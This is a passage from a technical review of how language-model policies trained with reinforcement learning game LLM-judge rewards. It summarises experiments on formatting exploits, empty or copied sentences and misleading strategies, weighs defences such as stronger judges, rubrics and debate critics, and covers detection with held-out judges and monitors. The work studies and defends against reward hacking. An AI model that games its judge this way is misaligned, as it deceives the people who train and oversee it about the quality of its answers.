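This fault is in the metric, not the judge, but it affects what a developer needs to measure. Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the type of failure mainly by testing each reward on prepared explanations, without examining what the policy tended to write. That was probably enough because the policies already cited four to six features at the start, so explanations with one feature too many were never rare.

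### Formatting and a long grading prompt

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found the case closest to ordinary question answering by accident while comparing 16 GRPO runs, which covered four models and four mixtures of rewards. In the relevant run, Qwen3-4B learned only from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one, using a long grading prompt with worked examples and many special rules.

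After about 400 uneventful training steps, the model's measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. In a final check on 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the correct answer or its main words. Testing on new questions didn't make the evaluation reliable, because the same judge graded the answers.

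The model had started writing long answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of invented background. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Su graded the same answers five times, and the share marked correct varied by only about one percentage point, so the judge was making the same mistakes each time.

To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models without changing their content. The share of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. For the exploiting model, it rose from 31.3% to 41.3% on SimpleQA but fell from 50.7% to 46.7% on HotpotQA. These results suggest that formatting influenced the judge. The test isn't conclusive, though, because Su didn't check how many reformatted answers contained the correct one, and GPT-4o could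 have corrected some facts while rewriting.

Su then replaced the grading prompt with five lines asking whether the two answers mean the same thing, and set the judge's temperature to 0. Many later runs with different models and data showed no reward hacking. But Su doesn't report repeating the original run with only the prompt changed, and 15 of the 16 original runs had shown no problem either. If the exploit had a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in each run, there would be about a one in three chance of not seeing it in another 16 runs. The short prompt may well be safer, but the evidence would be stronger if Su had repeated the same run several times with each prompt.

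Exposure might explain why this exploit appeared without being planted. Chat models already use headings and bullet points, so the policy would have produced the pattern often enough for the judge's bias to reinforce it. But Su didn't measure exposure, and it doesn't obviously explain why only one of the four models trained on HotpotQA alone found the exploit.

### What carries over to faithfulness judges

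Nobody appears to have tested exposure with a faithfulness judge. The basic argument should still hold, because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes and the judge accepts. But a faithfulness judge reads passages instead of a reference answer and gives a verdict on every statement.

When a judge scores each statement separately, one wrongly accepted statement in an answer of ten raises the score by only 0.1, but a policy writes many more statements than answers, so it has more chances to trigger an error. Smaller verdicts therefore don't remove the problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, where a judge also gives many small verdicts, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points under a weak judge.

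A typical faithfulness reward also resembles the easy mathematics problems, because the judge accepts most statements from the start. As with filler claims, an extra statement raises the expected score only if it is more likely to pass than the answer's average statement. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, about 87% of Qwen3.5-9B's sentences passed before training, so a type of unsupported sentence that passed 61% of the time would usually lower the score, and training would discourage it. Copied sentences passed more often than average and were already common, so a policy would probably learn to copy long before it found a rare judge error. Judge errors could affect training more on questions that the passages don't answer, because most honest attempts fail there and a wrongly accepted statement would score higher than they do.

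The passages may also determine which errors spread. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one particular wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared a wrong answer but kept the number of errors constant. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the model's accepted answers. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, but it ended at 16% on average when all the problems shared one wrong answer.

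This happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Each problem on which the checker accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all problems, and each rejection makes it less likely. The difference disappeared when Li and colleagues gave the model separate parameters for each problem. The 16% is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and whether training increased or reduced a widely accepted error depended on the learning rate. But errors shared by more problems did consistently better in every setup where training was stable.

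If the same holds for large models, the effects of a faithfulness judge's errors about particular passages would mostly fade during training. A judge might confuse two dates in one article, but it would reject the same kind of statement about other articles. Errors that don't depend on the passage, such as accepting a vague sentence or a confident style whatever the source contains, would be more dangerous. The judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run made this kind of error when it accepted the content-free phrase for almost every question.

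Researchers have looked for such errors in faithfulness scorers, but have not combined the search with training. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) collected common word pairs from the summaries that several factuality scorers rated highest, used them to find phrases with no factual content, and scored those phrases both alone and added to existing summaries. A test like this can measure the judge's contribution to a phrase's exposure. Measuring the policy's contribution would require counting how often it writes such phrases when it answers from retrieved passages. Training the policy would then show whether the most exposed phrase spreads first.

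## Do stronger judges or detailed rubrics prevent gaming?

Developers can try to reduce the mistakes that policies exploit by using a larger model as the judge, letting the judge reason before it scores, giving it a detailed rubric, or having another model point out an answer's flaws. Most of these methods have reduced or delayed gaming in some experiments, but none has reliably stopped it. The experiments covered mathematics, medical and science questions, and everyday requests, and none used retrieved passages.

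### Larger judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, using eight judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and output one word indicating whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the adjusted probability of a "yes". Wang ran GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty.

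In one pairing, the smaller policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. Over 150 steps, the judge's acceptance rate for the policy's answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy on those problems fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points, about one standard error, in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge.

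In the same pairing, accuracy hardly changed when the policy always chose its most probable next token. In the training logs, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose from 24% to 39% before falling again, but training had mostly made those samples more like the answer that was already most probable under the policy.

Wang measures how far a judge deteriorates by the fooled fraction,

*h* = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

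where FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training and FPR is its rate later on. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the judge now accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the results for the smaller policy. The later rates are averages over steps 101 to 150, and the last column compares with an accuracy of 33% before training.

| Judge | AUROC before training | False-positive rate, before → later | Fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
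|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge was harder to game, but size was a poor guide across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. A judge's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones before training was a better guide, and it correlated at −0.69 with the fooled fraction over the 12 pairings. Even the best judge ended up accepting almost half of the wrong answers.

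Two differences may explain why Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a judge's ordinary accuracy was a misleading guide to whether policies would exploit it. First, their judges included one that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned specifically for grading, and Wang's result is limited to judges without such training. Second, their policies wrote symbols and empty claims, which rarely appear in an ordinary accuracy test, while Wang's policies wrote fluent solutions with the kind of mistakes such a test contains.

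In one of these solutions, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer. Wang examined 220 accepted answers, none of which a filter for strange strings would catch. The first mistake was most often a wrong plan for solving the problem (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54).

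As a control, Wang repeated the training with correct labels as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy on 500 new problems rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so we can't attribute its lack of progress to the judge. But the judge probably did cause its fall to 25%, because the same policy ended at 32% with correct labels.

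Gaming may depend on the judge's own quality or on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. If the gap matters, a judge that works well today will become easier to exploit as policies improve. In two comparisons planned in advance, the policy exploited its judge sooner when the gap was larger, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. However, twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

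Mahmoud and colleagues found some further evidence that the judge matters more. They trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak judge. The larger policies wrote better answers, but in all three runs the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose by about 25 percentage points.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges had to answer immediately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that write out their reasoning first are harder to game. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of human judgment. This reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers to general requests from 0 to 9.

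Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these ratings. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO to match its scores. Liu and colleagues used the small judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge score the policies on 1,000 new requests.

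When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, every policy eventually gamed them. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the reference judge's scores fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither a judge with 14 billion parameters nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores kept rising until the end of training.

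The small judges' agreement with the reference judge would not have predicted this difference. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Did the policies' reference scores hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Yes |
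| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | No |

The amount of reasoning mattered too. Policies gamed an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that wrote about 200. Both judges produced weaker policies, on average, than the one that wrote nearly 1,000. Longer reasoning takes more compute, and running the reasoning judges took as many GPUs as training the policies.

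Despite the high reference scores, Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy had learned to mislead the judge instead of helping the user. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to counter this strategy, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers. The two policies based on Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

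The small judges may have learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. Answers that misled a small judge would then also mislead the reference judge, which would explain why the reference scores stayed high only when the small judges had been trained to imitate that judge. GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that several models share some weaknesses, although OpenAI made both of the judges that the policy misled. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings, so their results show that reasoning judges raised the scores from stronger judges, but not that they improved the answers.

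### Detailed rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with many small ones, as RAGAS faithfulness does. Liu and colleagues had their reference judge write a rubric for each request and gave the rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the smaller judge's agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9. But as the table above shows, policies still gamed the fine-tuned judge.

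Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in both domains.

Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, and counted the credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. The better judge kept gaming from growing during these runs, although the policy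 still earned some undeserved credit.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion.
- In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied, or a claim without the explanation the criterion required.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

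A faithfulness judge can make similar mistakes. A judge that accepts the sentence naming Nolan as director and Cruise as star makes the first kind.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the rubric itself was the problem. The panel compared the model's medical answers before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

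| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weights suggest a reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including things such as facts, lists of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to criteria about avoiding errors or other unwanted content, and no rubric can list every mistake an answer could make. After training, the share of the first group that answers met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

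Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, since they didn't retrain the policy with different weights. They also trained only once in each setting. The judges without a rubric had instructions to penalize padding, which probably lowered the overall ratings of long answers. But padding alone wouldn't explain the lower ratings for factual correctness.

A benchmark built like the reward can miss this problem. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the strong judge raised its score from 0.21 to 0.32. But when the panel rated HealthBench answers without the rubrics, overall quality fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. About three quarters of HealthBench's weight also goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something, so the benchmark shares part of the training reward's flaw.

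The stronger judge reduced this harm. On medical questions, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. Judge error must therefore have caused some of the damage in the weak-judge runs.

RAGAS faithfulness has the opposite imbalance, since it rewards a model for avoiding unsupported statements but not for including useful ones. That fits the shorter answers Pham and colleagues saw.

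### Repairing a rubric before training

If the fault is in the rubric, it makes sense to look for it before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts the city in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so even a perfect judge would give this answer full marks.

Their method, RubricArmor, has a language model search for such answers in a loop:

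1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task in some important way, and describes the flaw.
2. The judge that will supply the reward confirms that the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
4. Another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

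The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues first tested how often the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers. The average over nine test sets was 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written in one step. Most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the number per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing out the flawed answers.

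They then used GRPO to train three policies, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 real user requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest alternative had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, 40.0% against 39.6%. After a correction for answer length, RubricArmor led 33.6% to 31.9%, so the other policy had apparently gained more from writing longer answers.

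Yang and colleagues call this "indirect evidence" that their method reduces gaming. They report results after training but don't compare the reward with an independent score during training, so we can't tell how long a policy can train on a repaired rubric before learning to game it. The evaluation judge, GPT-4.1, is also closely related to GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the reward, so the two may share some mistakes.

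The method can repair only the flaws it finds. By default, the same model serves as the attacker, the separate judge and the repairer, so any flaw it doesn't detect will remain. The attacker's answers may also differ from the ones that the policy often writes and the judge rewards. And a new criterion can be too narrow. For example, one that checks which continent Paris is in wouldn't catch a false claim about the city's population. Yang and colleagues therefore see their method as a complement to changes made during training, such as randomly omitting some criteria.

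A similar search might work well on RAGAS scores. An attacker looking for an answer that is faithful and relevant but useless could soon find the sentence saying that *Oppenheimer* has a director and that an actor plays the title role. Requiring the answer to name both people would fix this, but it would take a separate list of criteria for each question, which RAGAS avoids.

### Adding a critic

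Another approach is to help the judge during training. In debate, a second model argues against each answer before the judge scores it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved about two thirds of the problems itself, and the policy soon solved more.

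One copy of the policy writes a solution and another writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If a share *r* of the votes favors the solution, the solver's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*. Both copies use the same weights, so the policy learns both roles. After training, developers use only the solver.

Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy peaked and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

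With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic made up 45% of the difference. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

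Other ways of helping the judge didn't work. When the judge compared two solutions at once, the solver gamed it faster. When the solver had to write numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly. Preliminary runs with a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver did no better than runs without a critic.

The critic can game the judge too. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in early experiments that didn't limit the length of the critique. The judge favored long critiques, so they won almost every debate. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic used capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws.

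Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Policies gamed this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped further, bringing accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. Weakening the judge both made it less accurate and put it further behind the policy, so the experiment can't answer Wang's question about which of the two matters.

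The judge still limits what a critic can achieve. A critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when Kenton and colleagues trained it on correct labels, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that, on code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. The benefit came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

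That is encouraging for faithfulness judging, because a critic could point to the exact statement that the passages don't support, and a judge can check that objection more easily than it can search a long answer for errors. But nobody appears to have trained a policy this way on retrieved passages. A critic that invents quotations, as the one facing the weakened judge did, could also mislead a judge that doesn't look them up.

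Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in training prevents this. Liu and colleagues' results fit this view, since their policy eventually misled judges much larger than itself. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge is a partial exception because the share of wrong credits didn't grow, though it might have in a longer run.

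### What a better judge leaves

A better judge corrects judge error but not metric error, which explains much of this pattern. The table applies this distinction to faithfulness. Its last row assumes that the retrieved passage is out of date.

| Answer | Source of the wrong score | Effect of a more accurate faithfulness judge |
|---|---|---|
| Names Nolan as director and Cruise as star | Judge error | Rejects the false half |
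| Makes an unsupported claim in a confident style | Judge error | Rejects it more often |
| Copies an accurate but unhelpful sentence | Metric error | None |
| States only that *Oppenheimer* has a director | Metric error | None |
| Corrects an outdated passage | Metric error | Penalizes the correction more reliably |

In the last row, a better judge actually makes the reward worse, because a weaker one might have let the correct statement pass.

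A developer could reduce metric error by asking the judge a broader question, such as whether the answer is good overall. A judge that answered correctly would reject the copied and empty answers and accept the correction. But the broader question is harder to answer and gives a policy more ways to mislead the judge, so it replaces some metric error with judge error. Liu and colleagues' judges rated overall quality, and policies gamed nearly all of them. Chen, Asai and colleagues likewise found that rewarding overall quality alone made long answers slightly less accurate. Narrow questions are easier to judge reliably, but the reward needs enough of them to cover what the reader wants, including whether the answer contains the requested facts.

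## How can gaming be detected?

The reward alone can't reveal gaming, because it rises both when answers improve and when the policy exploits the judge. A developer needs a second measurement that isn't used in training. This is usually another judge, but simple counts, reference answers and human readers can catch problems that a second judge misses.

### Comparing two judges during training

At regular intervals, the developer has the policy answer a fixed set of questions that aren't in the training data. The training judge and a held-out judge, ideally from a different model family, then score the same answers. The comparison is easiest to follow with the breakdown of a judge's score by Wang and colleagues into true quality, bias and noise. Averaging over many answers removes most of the noise, which leaves

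training judge's score = *Q* + *B*_train

held-out judge's score = *Q* + *B*_held

gap = *B*_train − *B*_held

where *Q* is the true quality of the answers and each *B* is a judge's bias. True quality cancels out of the gap. A constant gap, however large, therefore shows only that one judge is more lenient than the other by a fixed amount. If the policy learns to exploit the training judge, *B*_train grows and the gap widens.

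The table shows invented faithfulness scores for two training runs.

| Step | Run A: training judge | Run A: held-out judge | Run A: gap | Run B: training judge | Run B: held-out judge | Run B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

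In run A, both judges' scores improve by the same amount. In run B, the held-out score peaks around step 100 and ends below where it started, so the checkpoint from step 100 is probably the best one to keep. A developer with only the training judge's scores would think run B had gone better.

Small changes in the gap can be noise. If the difference between the two judges' scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 across answers, the average gap over 200 answers has a standard error of about 0.02. Run B's change of 0.01 by step 100 is then too small to distinguish from noise, but its change of 0.10 by step 200 is large enough.

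A widening gap between the training score and the held-out score doesn't prove gaming. If the training judge spreads its scores over more of the scale, the same real improvement will raise its average more than the held-out average. A held-out score that falls while the training score rises is stronger evidence, because a difference in spread can't reverse the direction of a change.

*SeekJudge* (2026) reports real examples of both patterns in agents learning to operate a computer, with a rule-based check of task completion as the second measurement. One judge, OS-Themis, was much too strict, but the agent didn't exploit this bias much. The judge's pass rate was 16.9 points below the rule-based rate at the start of training and 13.9 points below at the end. The pass rate from another judge, CUAJudge, rose by 30.1 points over 75 training steps, while the rule-based rate rose by only 5.1.

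In *Rubric Dropout*, a separate project from RubricArmor, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two rubric judges. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 other medical prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it only for these tests.

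The training judge's score and the held-out score both rose until about step 240, when the held-out score peaked at 31.2%. The held-out score then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44. The reward on the medical training questions did not reveal this decline, averaging 98% late in the run. In a similar run on science questions, the held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

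### When both judges miss the problem

If both judges share a weakness, the policy can raise *B*_train and *B*_held together, and the gap stays constant. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained on reasoning judges misled other judges in this way. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. If all their errors were equally correlated, the number of independent votes from *n* judges would be

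*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between any two judges. Two votes from nine judges implies a correlation of about 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 votes. A held-out judge from another family is still worth having, but a large panel may add little.

A held-out judge can also get worse during training, even though the policy never trains on its scores. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. A faithfulness judge may deteriorate less because it can check answers against the passages, while that judge had no reference answer to compare with.

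Comparing the reward with a held-out checker's score doesn't reveal gaming when the fault is in the metric itself. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on plain faithfulness and it learned to copy, the held-out checker's support rate rose from 82.5% to 96.1%. The reward rose slightly less, so the gap narrowed while the answers got worse. Llama-3.1-8B's empty sentences scored 99.8% with both checkers. A developer watching these figures would have thought the training was succeeding, although the two checkers' figures aren't strictly comparable because the held-out one scored only the sentences the model had written itself.

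Catching this kind of fault requires a measure that defines quality differently. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, used judges without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning signal that uses no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In each of four runs, this signal closely followed the scores from the stronger judges (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The training judge's score peaked at or just before the end of every run. A developer could use the signal to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

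### Testing detectors with a planted bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when gaming began, which makes it hard to tell how well a detector works. Wang and colleagues solved this by planting a known bias. Their reward was

reward = clean score + 0.5*b*

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge and *b* is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The ordinary judge's own errors cancel out of the gap between the reward and the clean score. The average gap is therefore exactly half the share of answers with the feature.

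Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. They did four runs on each task, one rewarding particular words, one friendly closing phrases, one self-praise and one a fixed format. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were friendly closings in instruction following and the fixed format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced the rewarded feature in those two runs, which would fit the exposure results of Lyu and colleagues.

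They dated the start of gaming to the first step at which both the gap and the share of answers with nearly full marks that contained the feature reached set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share, and used the step that came up most often. That step ranged from 68 to 478.

Gaming generally began earlier the more the exploited feature was associated with good answers. On instruction following, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and gaming began at step 478. It began at step 68 on medical questions, where friendly closings were equally common in good and bad answers. The earliest shortcuts may therefore be the hardest to recognize, because they look like ordinary features of good answers.

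A general benchmark can fail to detect the damage from gaming. After the self-praise run, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, rose from 10.3 to 10.5.

Wang and colleagues built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training logs. It receives the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the clean scores or any information about the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, writes code to count it, and looks more closely at the steps where the count rises.

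It detected gaming in all six runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents per run. Most of the error came from the format run, where gaming developed slowly. Two simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing the steps, missed gaming in three of the six runs. General-purpose coding agents detected gaming in all six, but their estimates of the start were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Comparing answers over time therefore seems to matter more than using a specialized detector, which mainly made the estimates of the start more accurate.

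The test covers only runs with gaming, so we don't know how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single planted bias that left visible traces, such as a repeated phrase. A policy that exploited a judge's tendency to accept partly correct sentences would be harder to catch this way.

### Counting likely shortcuts

Many of the shortcuts that faithfulness and relevance rewards encourage are easy to count. The thresholds in the table are examples from particular experiments, not standards.

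| Measure | Shortcut it reveals | Example threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | Leaving out anything risky | Below 85% of the starting model's length | Pham and colleagues |
| Share of copied text | Copying from the passages | More than 3 points above the starting model | Pham and colleagues |
| Refusal rate | Declining to answer | More than 3 points above the starting model | Pham and colleagues |
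| Share of supported sentences that add nothing to the question | Empty statements, restating the question | More than 3 points above the starting model | Pham and colleagues |
| Relevant and irrelevant claims per answer | Omission if relevant claims fall, filler if irrelevant ones rise | No established threshold | Amatya and colleagues |
| Coverage of a reference answer | Any shortcut that loses useful facts | No established threshold | Pham and colleagues |
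| Share of answers that are wrong but accepted | Exploiting judge errors | A rise of 5 points in two consecutive tests of 200 answers | Lyu and colleagues |
| Gap between judges, with a suspected shortcut | Exploiting a known bias | A gap of 0.08 to 0.12, with the shortcut in 15% to 30% of top-scoring answers | Wang and colleagues |

Most of these thresholds compare the policy with the model it started from, for the same reason that a constant gap is harmless. Wang and colleagues could use the gap itself because their two scores differed only by the planted bonus. With two ordinary judges, a developer should measure how much the gap has changed since training began.

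A single measure can miss gaming. In the plain GRPO runs by Pham and colleagues, copying rose for Qwen3.5-9B but fell for Llama-3.1-8B. The sign of gaming in Llama was the share of sentences that added nothing to the question, which rose from 25.8% to 58.9%. Both models' answers also fell far below 85% of their original length, and refusals disappeared in both runs.

The measure of empty sentences should also work for a relevance reward. The question about *Oppenheimer* already implies that the film has a director and that someone plays the title role, so a checker given only the question should accept those statements. The measure wouldn't catch a model that repeats itself. Lyu and colleagues' audit of exposure before training can suggest other patterns to count for a particular judge.

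Coverage is probably the most useful measure when reference answers exist, because a policy can't raise it by leaving things out. Pham and colleagues had a judge divide each reference answer into key points and count how many the model's answer conveyed. The untrained models covered 45.0% on average. Training on faithfulness with a KL penalty lowered this to 42.0%, and the copy penalty lowered it to 31.4%, although the faithfulness score rose in both cases. Coverage doesn't measure extra false claims or padding, so it can't replace the other measures.

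Pham and colleagues used their thresholds to compare finished models, but a developer who applies them throughout training will get some false alarms. If a model refuses 5% of questions and the test set has 300, a rise of 3 percentage points will appear by chance roughly one time in twenty. Checking several measures at many checkpoints makes a false alarm likely. Larger test sets and Lyu and colleagues' rule of waiting for two consecutive tests both help reduce false alarms.

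A real change can also be harmless. Refusals should rise if the starting model often guessed when the passages didn't contain the answer. The developer should therefore track refusals separately for questions that the passages do and don't answer. This requires labeling each question, which a judge model can do with some errors. In Pham and colleagues' study, two judge models agreed on whether the passages contained the answer for 84% of 300 questions.

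### Human audit

To detect what it calls grader hacking, OpenAI suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts. A policy that has learned to exploit its grader scores well with the grader and badly with the experts. Human reviewers can also notice shortcuts that nobody thought to measure, but human review is slow and expensive, so audits tend to be small.

If the share of unsupported statements doubles from 10% to 20% during training, a developer needs about 200 human-labelled statements from each of the two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 from each, the developer would miss it about 70% of the time. The human tests by Pham and colleagues fit this pattern, in that they gave a clear result with 250 pairs of sentences but not with 75 pairs of whole answers.

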